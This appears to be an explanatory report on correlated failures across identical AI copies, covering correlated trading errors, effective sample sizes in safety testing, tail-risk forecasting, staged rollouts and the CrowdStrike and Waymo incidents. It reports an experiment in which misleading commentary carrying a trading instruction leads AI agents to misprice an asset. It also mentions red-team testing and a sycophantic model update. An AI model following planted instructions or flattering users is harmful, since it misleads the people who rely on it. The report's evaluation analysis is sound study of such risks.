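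A trader who buys an asset for $100 when it is worth $120 helps correct the price. For each model, Ross and colleagues estimated how much of its trading followed from the gap between price and value, and set that part aside. They then calculated how closely the rest of the trading moved together in each of the 21 pairs of models.

Pairs of more capable models had more correlated errors. Capability and a shared provider together explained 47.5% of the variation between pairs when the researchers measured capability by users' votes in Chatbot Arena, and 58.0% when they used an exam, MMLU-Pro. Capability accounted for almost all of the explained variation, and the effect of a shared provider was not statistically significant in either case. About half of the variance for a single model was shared, and adding models can't reduce that part.

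These results rest on little data. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and one unusual model can shift six results at once. The evidence on providers is weaker still. An appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of them include only three pairs in which both models come from the same company, which is too few to show that the provider doesn't matter.

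Correlated trades also aren't necessarily errors. Two good models that respond sensibly to the same analyst's report will look correlated, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. Weaker models may look less correlated partly because their answers vary more from run to run, and averaging five responses removes only some of that noise.

The researchers then simulated a market in a single asset, where AI agents traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. As AI agents replaced random traders, the average distance between price and true value, called the tracking error, fell for all three models tested, because the agents all traded in the same direction and that direction was correct. In markets with no random traders, the error settled at 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for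 Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it placed smaller orders in response to the same gap between price and true value.

In the next experiment, every agent received eight pieces of commentary each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. If the true value was 120 and the price was 100, an agent that believed the commentary would put the value at about 92 to 96 and sell when it should buy. Tracking error now rose as AI agents replaced random traders, reaching five to seven times the baseline when every trader was an AI agent. The share of orders that pushed the price the right way fell from 100% under neutral commentary to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

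The commentary misled the agents about the value and included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures whether they follow instructions. Ross and colleagues also ran each version of the market only three times, compared with five in the earlier simulation, so the exact multiple is uncertain.

Each market contained copies of only one AI model, so the simulations did not compare mixed markets with uniform ones, or strongly correlated models with weakly correlated ones. The claim that better models can create riskier systems draws on results from both the trading scenarios and the simulated markets, and no single experiment tested it. The simulations are better evidence about the effect of shared inputs. The same commentary misled models from two companies in separate markets, so a market that mixed them would probably have mispriced the asset too.

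## Why tests of single copies miss shared failures

A tester could have recorded a million orders from the AI traders in Ross and colleagues' markets under neutral commentary without learning how they would respond to misleading commentary, because every run would have shared the same condition. A condition here means everything that affects a copy's chance of failure apart from its own random choices.

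### What a million runs are worth

Suppose a tester runs a model n times, with m runs in each of n/m conditions picked at random. Two runs in the same condition have a correlation of ρ, and runs in different conditions are independent. The share of runs that fail then varies between conditions just as the share of copies that fail varies between days in a fleet, with variance p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]. Averaging over n/m conditions divides this by n/m, so

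Var(measured failure rate) = p(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / n.

For n independent runs, the variance would be p(1 − p)/n. The grouped runs therefore measure the failure rate only as precisely as a smaller number of independent ones, called the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

A million runs spread over 100 conditions, with ρ = 0.1, give about as much information as 1,000 independent runs. Another nine million runs in the same 100 conditions would add the equivalent of about one more independent run. With more runs in the same conditions, the equivalent number of independent runs can't exceed the number of conditions divided by ρ, which is 1,000 here.

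Repeated questions to language models approach this limit very quickly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark, depending on the model and the prompt.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the same correlation for agents that search the web. They ran two older OpenAI models 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test of tasks that need reasoning and tools. On the hardest questions the correlation between runs was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5. GPT-5 got those questions wrong 56% of the time, but if one run got a question wrong, a second run would also get it wrong about 84% of the time.

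Mustahsan and colleagues see a high correlation as desirable because one run is then a good guide to the next, and they would trust a gain in accuracy only if the correlation rose too. For a company that runs thousands of copies, a high correlation also means that if one copy fails a task, most of the others probably will too.

For a fixed number of runs, trying more questions gives a more precise estimate than repeating the same ones. If differences between questions cause five times as much variance as the model's randomness, four runs on each of 100 questions give a standard error (the standard deviation of the estimate) 68% smaller than 40 runs on each of ten.

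Taken to the limit, this advice means one run per condition, which gives the best estimate of the average failure rate but no estimate of ρ. Measuring ρ takes at least two runs in the same condition. Using two loses little precision. With ρ = 0.1 again, a million runs over 500,000 conditions estimate the average failure rate about as precisely as 909,000 independent runs.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 responses per model, but to only 90 prompts. It multiplies the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries to predict the number of failures in use. This is correct as an average, but if the correlation between responses to the same prompt (ρ) is 0.5, the 9,000 responses give only about as much information as 180 independent ones.

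### When a test finds no failures

If a model fails at rate p, n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n, a result called the rule of three. Drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies it to tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. If 520 prompts produce no harmful response, the rate is probably below 0.57%.

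No failures in a million independent runs would put the rate below about 3 in a million. But if the million runs cover only 100 conditions, the sample of conditions is 100, and the tester can conclude only that fewer than about 3% of conditions are bad ones. (This assumes enough runs in each condition to reveal a fault that is there.)

Suppose that all 10,000 copies in the running example face the same new condition each day, that every copy fails if the condition is bad, and that each copy's failure costs $1,000. A tester who treated the runs as independent would put the expected harm below $30 a day. But the runs covered only 100 conditions, so the tester can conclude only that the expected harm is below about $300,000 a day. The results are compatible with the whole fleet failing on 11 days a year.

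Grouped runs give the right failure rate on average, by linearity of expectation, but most testers can still find no failures. If one condition in 1,000 makes every copy fail and each tester tries 100 random conditions, about 90% of testers would find no failures. Most of the others would find one bad condition and report a failure rate of 1%, ten times the true rate.

For the 1,000 effective runs, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide, because the formula for effective sample size describes variance, not the chance that a test finds no failures.

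A test can be far more likely to miss failures in one model than in another, even when the two have the same failure rate and nearly the same correlation. Consider two models that each fail on 0.1% of runs, with a correlation (ρ) of about 0.1 between runs in the same condition. The first fails 10% of the time in 1% of conditions and never in the rest. A million runs spread over 100 conditions have a 37% chance of finding no failures in this model, the same as 1,000 independent runs. The second model's failure rate follows a beta distribution across conditions, and the chance is about 0.2% because more of its conditions produce at least a few failures. A test that finds no failures is therefore strong evidence against the second kind of model but weak evidence against the first.

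All these limits also require testers to pick conditions at random from those the copies will meet. Kaur points out that without some such link between test and use, a clean test places no limit on harm in deployment, because almost all real use could involve a condition that the test almost never included. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real conversations and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real conversations. But the real conversations were mostly ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how much the test prompts differ from actual attacks.

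Published results rarely include enough detail to work out an effective sample size. The document Anthropic released with Claude 2 reports that testers collected five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four of the prompts. About half of the responses to one flagged prompt were problematic, which is a sign of correlation. But the document doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response. Kaur reviewed nine public documents of this kind and found that none described how failures were grouped.

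### Better error bars and forecasts

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a correction that social scientists already use. The usual formula treats every question as independent. The clustered formula also takes each pair of questions in the same group, multiplies their scores' differences from the average, and adds up the products. If a model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

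On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the usual one, so the test gave only as much information as about 1,000 independent questions. The 2,500 questions in MGSM (250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages) were equivalent to about 700 independent ones. The software library *evalci* (2026) now automates the correction.

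Clustered standard errors describe how precisely a test measures the average score over the larger population of questions from which its questions were drawn. They can't reveal a cause of failure that no question triggered. If every answer is correct, no score differs from the average, so the standard error is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticise the usual error bars for this reason in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and recommend Bayesian ones, which start from a range of possible failure rates and update it with the results. If the tester initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, n successes in a row give a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/(n + 1), which is close to the 3/n given by the rule of three.

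In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues measure the share of responses to each test query that show some harmful behaviour (q in the formula for the correlation between copies). They then use the ten queries with the highest shares to predict the highest share in a much larger set of queries.

Suppose the worst query in 100 produces harm once in 10⁶ responses, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the worst query in 100,000 would produce harm about once in 60 responses. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value.

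Jones and colleagues mainly study whether at least one harmful response will appear, which is the right question when one is enough to cause the harm. But their forecast for the worst query also helps predict joint failures. Suppose one new query reaches every copy each day, and let q be the probability that a given query produces a harmful response. The highest q among the year's 365 queries is then the share of copies that will fail on the worst day. In this case the method covers some causes of failure that appear in no test, namely rare queries from the same population as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when that population changes, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

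Measuring a very small q by direct sampling takes thousands of responses per query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues reduce this number by a factor of 10 to 20. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful responses common, then reduce the weight of each response in proportion to how much the alteration raised its probability. If half of the altered model's responses are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times more likely than in the original model, the original model's rate of harmful responses is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

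Testing one response per query can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Its single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 random responses to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. Rewording had an even larger effect. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. Copies whose users phrase the same request differently may therefore fail together less often than copies that receive identical text.

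Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst query in a held-out set. They pooled 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests and used a random 30% to forecast the rest. If they split the pool by rewording, as their description suggests, nearly every request had versions in both parts, so the test provides little evidence about new kinds of requests. Because the runs were grouped by request, the number of independent requests was closer to 309 than to 7,725.

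Neither forecasting method covers a faulty update or a failed network. Either event changes q for many queries at once, and queries tested before an update contain no information about it.

### Scoring by shared cause

An analyst can instead build the score from causes. This means listing the conditions that could make copies fail, estimating the chance of each on a given day and the number of copies that would fail, and applying the harm function h to that number:

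score = Σ P(cause) × h(copies that fail).

Two hypothetical models, A and B, each have 10,000 copies, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. As in the example with repair crews, the first 50 failures in a day cost $1,000 each and each one after that costs $5,000. Model A averages about ten failures a day, all unrelated, so its score is $10,000. Model B also averages about ten a day, but only five of those are unrelated and the rest come from two shared causes.

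| Cause of model B's failures | Chance on a given day | Copies that fail | Harm on such a day | Average harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | Every day | 5 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Odd input sent to 200 copies, half of which fail | 1 in 50 | 100 | $300,000 | $6,000 |
| Faulty update to all copies, 30% of which fail | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $14.8 million | $14,800 |

Model B's score is $25,800 a day, but its per-copy failure rate alone would give it a score of $10,000, the same as model A's. A tester who tried only ordinary conditions would see model B fail once in 2,000 runs, which would make it look twice as safe as model A. Testing on 100 random days would have an 87% chance of including the odd input but only about a 10% chance of including the faulty update, which causes most of the harm.

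Adding up the expected harm from each cause still assumes that harms are additive, though on a smaller scale. On a day with a faulty update, the crews are already overwhelmed, so the five unrelated failures also cost $5,000 each. Counting every combination of causes raises model B's average to about $26,200, so the sum of the rows was less than 2% too low. The error would be larger if the causes tended to occur together. A storm that cuts power, disrupts networks and sends odd inputs to every car in a city should have its own row.

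An incident can also fit two rows, for example when a faulty update makes copies mishandle an odd input. The analyst then has to count it in only one row.

The number of copies that fail will vary from one occasion to the next, and calculating harm from the average number can understate the average harm. If the odd input were equally likely to make 20 or 180 copies fail, the average number would still be 100, but the average harm would be $360,000 instead of the $300,000 calculated from that number.

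Insurers build similar tables for hurricanes and earthquakes. Each row of an event table describes one simulated disaster, with its yearly frequency and the loss it would cause across all the insurer's policies. Multiplying each row's frequency by its loss and adding the results gives the average annual loss. The insurer could get the same average by adding up expected losses house by house, but only the event table shows how many houses one storm would destroy. Adding up the frequencies of the rows with losses above a chosen size also gives the chance of a loss that large. For model B, the chance of at least one day with a loss above $10 million is 31% a year.

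Insurers have long weather records and know the locations of the houses they insure. An AI company may not know which of its customers use the same supplier or give their agents the same documents, and a new version of the model can make earlier failure records out of date.

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes borrowing data from similar systems until better figures exist. For an AI-driven warehouse robot, Perrier would start with the records of ordinary robots and add a small probability of an extreme failure. Experts would choose this probability and later revise it. Perrier also links the stages of one workflow, such as picking and delivery, so that they can fail together, and lets the total harm be any function of the separate losses. The same method could link copies of one model.

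### Causes missing from the list

Any probability assigned to a cause nobody has thought of is a guess. Leaving such causes out of the table assigns them a probability of zero, which is the most optimistic guess.

A company's operating record gives only a loose limit on the risk of a shared failure. If its fleet has run for 500 days without every copy failing at once, the rule of three puts the daily chance of such a failure below 0.6%, provided the days are independent and the future resembles the past. A failure of all 10,000 copies would cost $49.8 million, so the limit on expected harm is about $300,000 a day, more than ten times the total for model B's known causes. Lowering the limit to that total would take about 16 years without such a failure, far longer than any version of a model stays in use.

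People who disagree about how common bad conditions are will disagree almost as much after a test that finds none. A test of 100 random conditions will find no bad ones about 90% of the time if one condition in 1,000 is bad, and about 95% of the time if one in 2,000 is. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still think them almost equally likely after it.

A company can use its records of past joint failures to estimate how complete its list of known causes is. *STADS* (2018) treats software errors as species that a biologist is still discovering, and applies an estimate developed by Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation reveals a new species is roughly the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If a company has recorded 50 joint failures, and five had causes that appear only once in the records, the next joint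 failure has about a 10% chance of having a new cause.

For this estimate, the company has to count each joint failure once, however many copies it affects. If 3,000 copies each log the same faulty update and every log entry is counted, its cause will seem to have occurred 3,000 times, and the estimated chance of a new cause could fall to zero. The method also covers only errors that the same kind of search could find, so it can't be used to estimate the chance of an entirely new form of attack.

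For many decisions a rough guess is enough. If models A and B are equally exposed to unknown causes, the guess adds the same amount to both scores, and model A is still the better choice. When the guess does matter, the analyst can work out how large it must be to change the decision. If an unforeseen failure of all 10,000 copies happened once in about 14 years, it would add an average of $10,000 a day, as much as all of model A's known failures. Baidu's and Waymo's robotaxis each had a mass stoppage between December 2025 and March 2026, so once in 14 years doesn't seem pessimistic, at least for robotaxis.

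The critic is right, though, that a guessed row can outweigh the others. One engineer might expect such a failure every five years, which would add $27,000 a day, and another every 50 years, which would add $2,700. A company that wanted a low score could use the second estimate. Publishing the known causes separately from the range for unknown ones would be more honest. Kaur similarly proposes that, for harms too rare to test, developers state that a clean result can't establish safety and name the other evidence they rely on.

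A company can estimate the $49.8 million without guessing a probability, by asking what would happen if every copy failed tomorrow, as nuclear regulators do for reactor software.

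## Measures against joint failure and what they cost

A company can reduce joint failures by limiting how many copies a shared cause reaches, how long it acts, or how alike the copies' weaknesses are. Some measures prevent failures. Others leave the average number of failures unchanged but spread them over more days, which helps only if failures do more harm when they coincide.

The table compares ways of handling model B's faulty update, which arrives about once every 1,000 days and makes 30% of the copies that receive it fail once. The repair costs are the same as before.

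| What the company does | Failures from one faulty update | Average failures a day | Average harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates all 10,000 copies at once | 3,000 | 3 | $14,800 |
| Updates 100 copies, sees 30 fail and withdraws the update | 30 | 0.03 | $30 |
| Updates 100 copies a day for 100 days and never notices the fault | 3,000 | 3 | $3,000 |
| Updates every copy at once, then halts the fleet after half the failures | 1,500 | 1.5 | $7,300 |

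Updating in stages prevents failures only if somebody notices the fault and stops the update. If nobody does, just as many copies fail, but the crews can handle 30 failures a day at $1,000 each. If each failure cost $1,000 no matter how many happened at once, spreading them out would save no money.

### Staged release and the CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to Falcon, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike's security software, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), but many of them belonged to companies that run critical services. Falcon contains AI models, but the fault was in ordinary configuration data, so the outage is evidence about identical copies in general, not AI in particular.

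The update required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the missing one, it read past the end of a list and crashed Windows. Falcon had passed 12 automated test cases and a stress test, and four earlier updates of this type had worked. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that these tests and updates all accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon never had to look there. Their success therefore gave almost no information about an update that did check that position.

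Before the July 2024 outage, CrowdStrike already released new versions of its Falcon software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It did not stage configuration updates, which it used to respond quickly to new attacks. After the outage, it began staging these too, starting with a small test group and waiting before each expansion to a larger one. Even a small first group would probably have revealed the fault in the July update, because the update crashed a computer the next time Windows sent Falcon a certain kind of notification.

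Staging works less well for faults that rarely appear. If an update makes each copy fail on one day in 1,000, a first group of 100 copies has a 90% chance of getting through its first day without a failure. Waymo had this problem with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which made its cars drive past stopped school buses. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident came on September 22, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Several weeks of narrower use had apparently not revealed the fault. OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic update failed instead because the users who tried it liked it. Staging also can't reverse a leak, since a secret revealed by the first group stays revealed after the update is withdrawn.

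Staging also delays useful updates. Suppose an update repairs a fault that causes five incidents a day, and staging delays the repair by four days on average. The delay allows 20 more incidents, which cost $20,000 in total, while catching one bad update in the first group saves about $14.8 million. Staging is then worthwhile if more than about 1 in 740 updates is bad. For a security update, a four-day delay could cause far greater losses, because attackers may already be using the weakness that the update fixes.

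### Halts and caps on exposure

CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes. Computers that connected later were safe, but those that had already crashed stayed down. A halt prevents the most harm when damage builds up over time, for example when agents keep sending wrong payments, and prevents little when each copy does all its damage in the first minute.

Halting a fleet is also a joint failure, because every customer loses the service at once. The robotaxis in Wuhan apparently stopped because of a safety rule. Suppose halting all 10,000 copies costs $1 million and would prevent the full $14.8 million of harm from a faulty update. The company should halt the fleet if the chance that the alarm is real is above about 7%. If the halt costs $10 million, perhaps because hospitals depend on the copies, the chance has to be above about 68%.

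A cap on exposure is narrower because it stops copies only from doing the tasks that trigger a fault. When Waymo recalled its cars in June 2026 for entering closed freeway construction zones, it had no repair ready and restricted freeway driving in the meantime, according to a letter from the regulator, NHTSA, titled *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). It acted faster in April, when it tightened its weather restrictions on the same day a car entered a flooded lane, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

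These caps reduced expected harm from Waymo's cars, because a car that stays off the freeway can't enter a closed section. They also removed useful trips. Whether people were safer overall depends on how they travelled instead, and a cap can raise total harm if those trips are made with a worse driver.

### Several models in place of one

Staging, halts and caps leave the shared weakness in place. A company could instead divide the work among several models with different weaknesses. The next table replaces model B with ten models, each running 1,000 copies. It assumes that the models' faults are unrelated, which is the most favourable assumption for diversity.

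| Cause of failures | Model B alone | Ten equally reliable models | Ten models that fail 50% more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | $5,000 | $5,000 | $7,500 |
| Odd input sent to 200 copies | $6,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Faulty update | $14,800 | $13,000 | $19,500 |
| Average harm a day | $25,800 | $20,000 | $30,000 |

An odd input now reaches only 20 copies of each model. If one model mishandles it, ten copies fail, and the crews can cope. A faulty update makes 300 copies fail instead of 3,000, but such updates are ten times as common because the company has ten models to update. Three hundred failures still overwhelm the crews, so the harm from updates falls by only 12%.

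Replacing model B with ten equally reliable models leaves the average number of failures unchanged, so the whole saving comes from spreading the failures out. The saving disappears once the replacements fail about 29% more often than model B. If they fail 50% more often, the company is worse off by $4,200 a day, even though no fault affects more than one model.

Using ten weaker models instead of model B protects much better against a disaster that requires 1,000 failures in one day. Model B has such a day once in 1,000 days. The ten weaker models practically never do, because at least four would need a faulty update on the same day. Shared faults would make such a day more likely, and if more than two-thirds of the weaker models' faulty updates hit all ten at once, perhaps through a common supplier, the disaster is more likely than with model B. If faults are independent but 300 failures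 are enough, the ten weaker models are about 15 times as likely as model B to cause the disaster.

A company that uses ten models also has to test all ten. If it splits a million independent runs evenly among them and sees no failures, it can conclude only that each model's failure rate is below 3 in 100,000. With a single model, the same million runs would put the limit at 3 in a million. Choosing models from different companies may not make their faults unrelated, since having the same provider did not predict correlation among the AI traders.

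### What experiments show about mixing models

Mixing models that answer the same question can also correct individual errors, but the evidence for this is mixed. Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among five programs was 94% reliable when one model wrote them all and 91% reliable when several models did, although mixing achieved a larger share of the improvement that would be possible if programs failed independently. Strong models produced more acceptable programs, so they probably supplied more of the same-model groups. Changing a model's instructions made almost no difference to how often its programs failed together, so a company can't get much diversity by rewriting its prompts.

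In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 27 of the 48 programs never failed in a million tests, including every accepted program written by OpenAI's Codex. Voting could not have improved on any of those 27. But the worst program failed 10,469 times, while no voting group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting was useful mainly as protection against choosing a bad program, which matters most to a company that can't tell in advance which program is best.

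A model in a diverse group can also have the right answer when the group has no way to identify it. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), at least one of three models was right on 90.3% of questions. The most common answer was right on only 73.7%, compared with 78.8% for the best single model. A selector trained to choose among the answers reached 79.7%. The three models gave about as much information as 1.79 independent ones.

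The evidence for diversity is stronger in forecasting, perhaps because averaging probabilities can make use of a partly independent opinion even when it would be outvoted. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among models. The best split used four models, because a second forecast from the same model adds little. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) trained a method to combine estimates from 15 models and found that it gave more weight to models with independent errors than to accurate ones. The rank correlation between weight and independence was 0.48, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with so few models.

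Even in a well-chosen mixture, adding more correlated models can stop reducing the error, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves.

### Random choices and separate training

Decision-makers who share a model can also make some choices at random. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues for this as a matter of fairness and as a way to learn about people the model would always reject.

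If ten employers share a model and each interviews a random 10% of the applicants the model rejects, someone whom it wrongly rejects everywhere has a 65% chance of at least one interview. But if the number of interviews is fixed, each random one takes a place from somebody the model ranked higher. When the model is usually right, the employers make more mistakes in total, but the mistakes fall less often on the same people. The same kind of randomness would make a safety filter much easier to defeat. If the filter let through a random 10% of the requests it would otherwise block, an attacker who sent a harmful request ten times would also have a 65% chance of getting it through at least once.

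In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) look for a way to keep the decision-makers' models accurate while making them fail on different people. They measure joint failure by the conjunctive error, which is the chance that all k models get the same person wrong. They ask whether k models trained on one dataset can fail together about as rarely as k models trained on separate datasets. In hiring, this approach keeps each employer's model separate, whereas an ensemble merges the models into a single decision-maker.

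Training a model again on the same data may fix an error caused by an unlucky random choice, such as the model's starting weights, but it won't fix one caused by a lack of relevant cases in the data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual background. A dataset of 1,000 qualified applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody like that, in which case every model trained on it may reject such people. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 applicants. Cohen and colleagues prove that some extra data is unavoidable in the worst case.

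Their main positive result is for training methods that are stable across datasets. Let q be the chance that one trained model gets a particular person wrong. Let δ be the chance that its answer for that person changes when the developer switches to another dataset from the same population but keeps the random choices the same. Provided q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √δ of datasets,

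P(all k models fail) ≤ (2q + √δ)ᵏ.

With a stable method, the answer depends almost entirely on the random choices, so making new choices for each model gives each a nearly independent chance of being right. If q = 5% and δ = 0.0001, the chance that three models all fail is at most 0.13% on at least 99% of datasets, but it could be much higher on the rest. Across all datasets, the best limit the proof gives is about 0.5%, compared with 5% for one shared model and 0.0125% for three models trained on separate datasets.

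The amount of data that stability requires grows roughly with 1/δ², which is 100 million in this example. Training three models on separate datasets takes only three times as much data as training one. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate datasets unless a developer needs stability for another reason.

A developer who can't collect more data can split the existing data between two models. Suppose a model trained on all the data is wrong about 5% of people, and models trained on half of it are each wrong about 10%. If two firms share the full model, both fail the same 5% of people. If the firms instead use the two models trained on separate halves, and those models fail independently, both firms fail only 1% of people. But each firm makes twice as many mistakes, so if harms add, splitting the data doubles the total harm. Splitting is worthwhile only if being failed by both firms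 is much worse than being failed by one.

Cohen and colleagues prove theorems, mainly for yes-or-no decisions, and report no experiments. A further problem is that products built on the same foundation model can all fail the same person. Suppose one foundation model in ten would make every product built on it fail a certain person. Three products that share a foundation model would then all fail that person 10% of the time. Using three independently trained foundation models would reduce this to 0.1%, but few companies could afford to train their own.

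### One repair for every copy

Replacing identical copies with varied ones also makes repairs less effective. A fault found in one of a set of identical copies is present in all of them, and one update may repair them all. Suppose a fault makes a copy fail once per 100,000 days of use on average. In a fleet of 10,000 identical copies, the fault appears after about ten days, and if one failure is enough to find and repair it, it causes one incident. If the fleet instead consists of ten models with 1,000 copies each, and each model has a different fault of this kind, there are ten incidents, and each fault takes about 100 days to appear. Over a long period, shared repairs can therefore lower the average failure rate.

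NHTSA reasoned in the same way after a Waymo car in Georgia drove past a stopped school bus in 2025. Because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, the agency concluded that similar earlier incidents were very likely. The fault was present in 3,067 cars. A change in how the software predicted other road users' behaviour had caused cars to drive on as if they were blocking the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It updated every car between November 5 and 17, eight weeks after the first known incident, which is faster than anyone could retrain 3,067 human drivers.

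The repair does not seem to have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out whether it had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated the whole fleet, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that schools in Austin have recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. Later changes may have worked, but schools were closed for part of that time.

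At least one of the later incidents had a cause outside the software. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Updating the driving software can't correct a worker's mistake, although it could make the car less likely to accept a wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so replacing Waymo's cars with ordinary drivers might not have made the children safer.

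An update also can't repair a copy that can't receive it. CrowdStrike's crashed computers had no automatic fix, and someone had to restart some of them in a special mode, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. The number of Windows machines online and running Falcon did not return to about 99% of its usual level until July 29, ten days after the outage. An AI company can replace a model on its own servers much faster, but it can't recall weights that customers have downloaded.

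A repair shared by identical copies either works on all of them or fails on all of them. If a repair has an 80% chance of working, a single repair for 10,000 identical copies leaves either none or all of them faulty. If the copies are instead split among ten models of 1,000 copies each, with a separate repair for each model, about two models remain faulty. The average is 2,000 faulty copies in both cases, but a company that wrongly believes it has repaired its whole fleet may also remove other protections or refuse to add them. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it said its recent fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The car in Austin drove past the bus about five weeks later.
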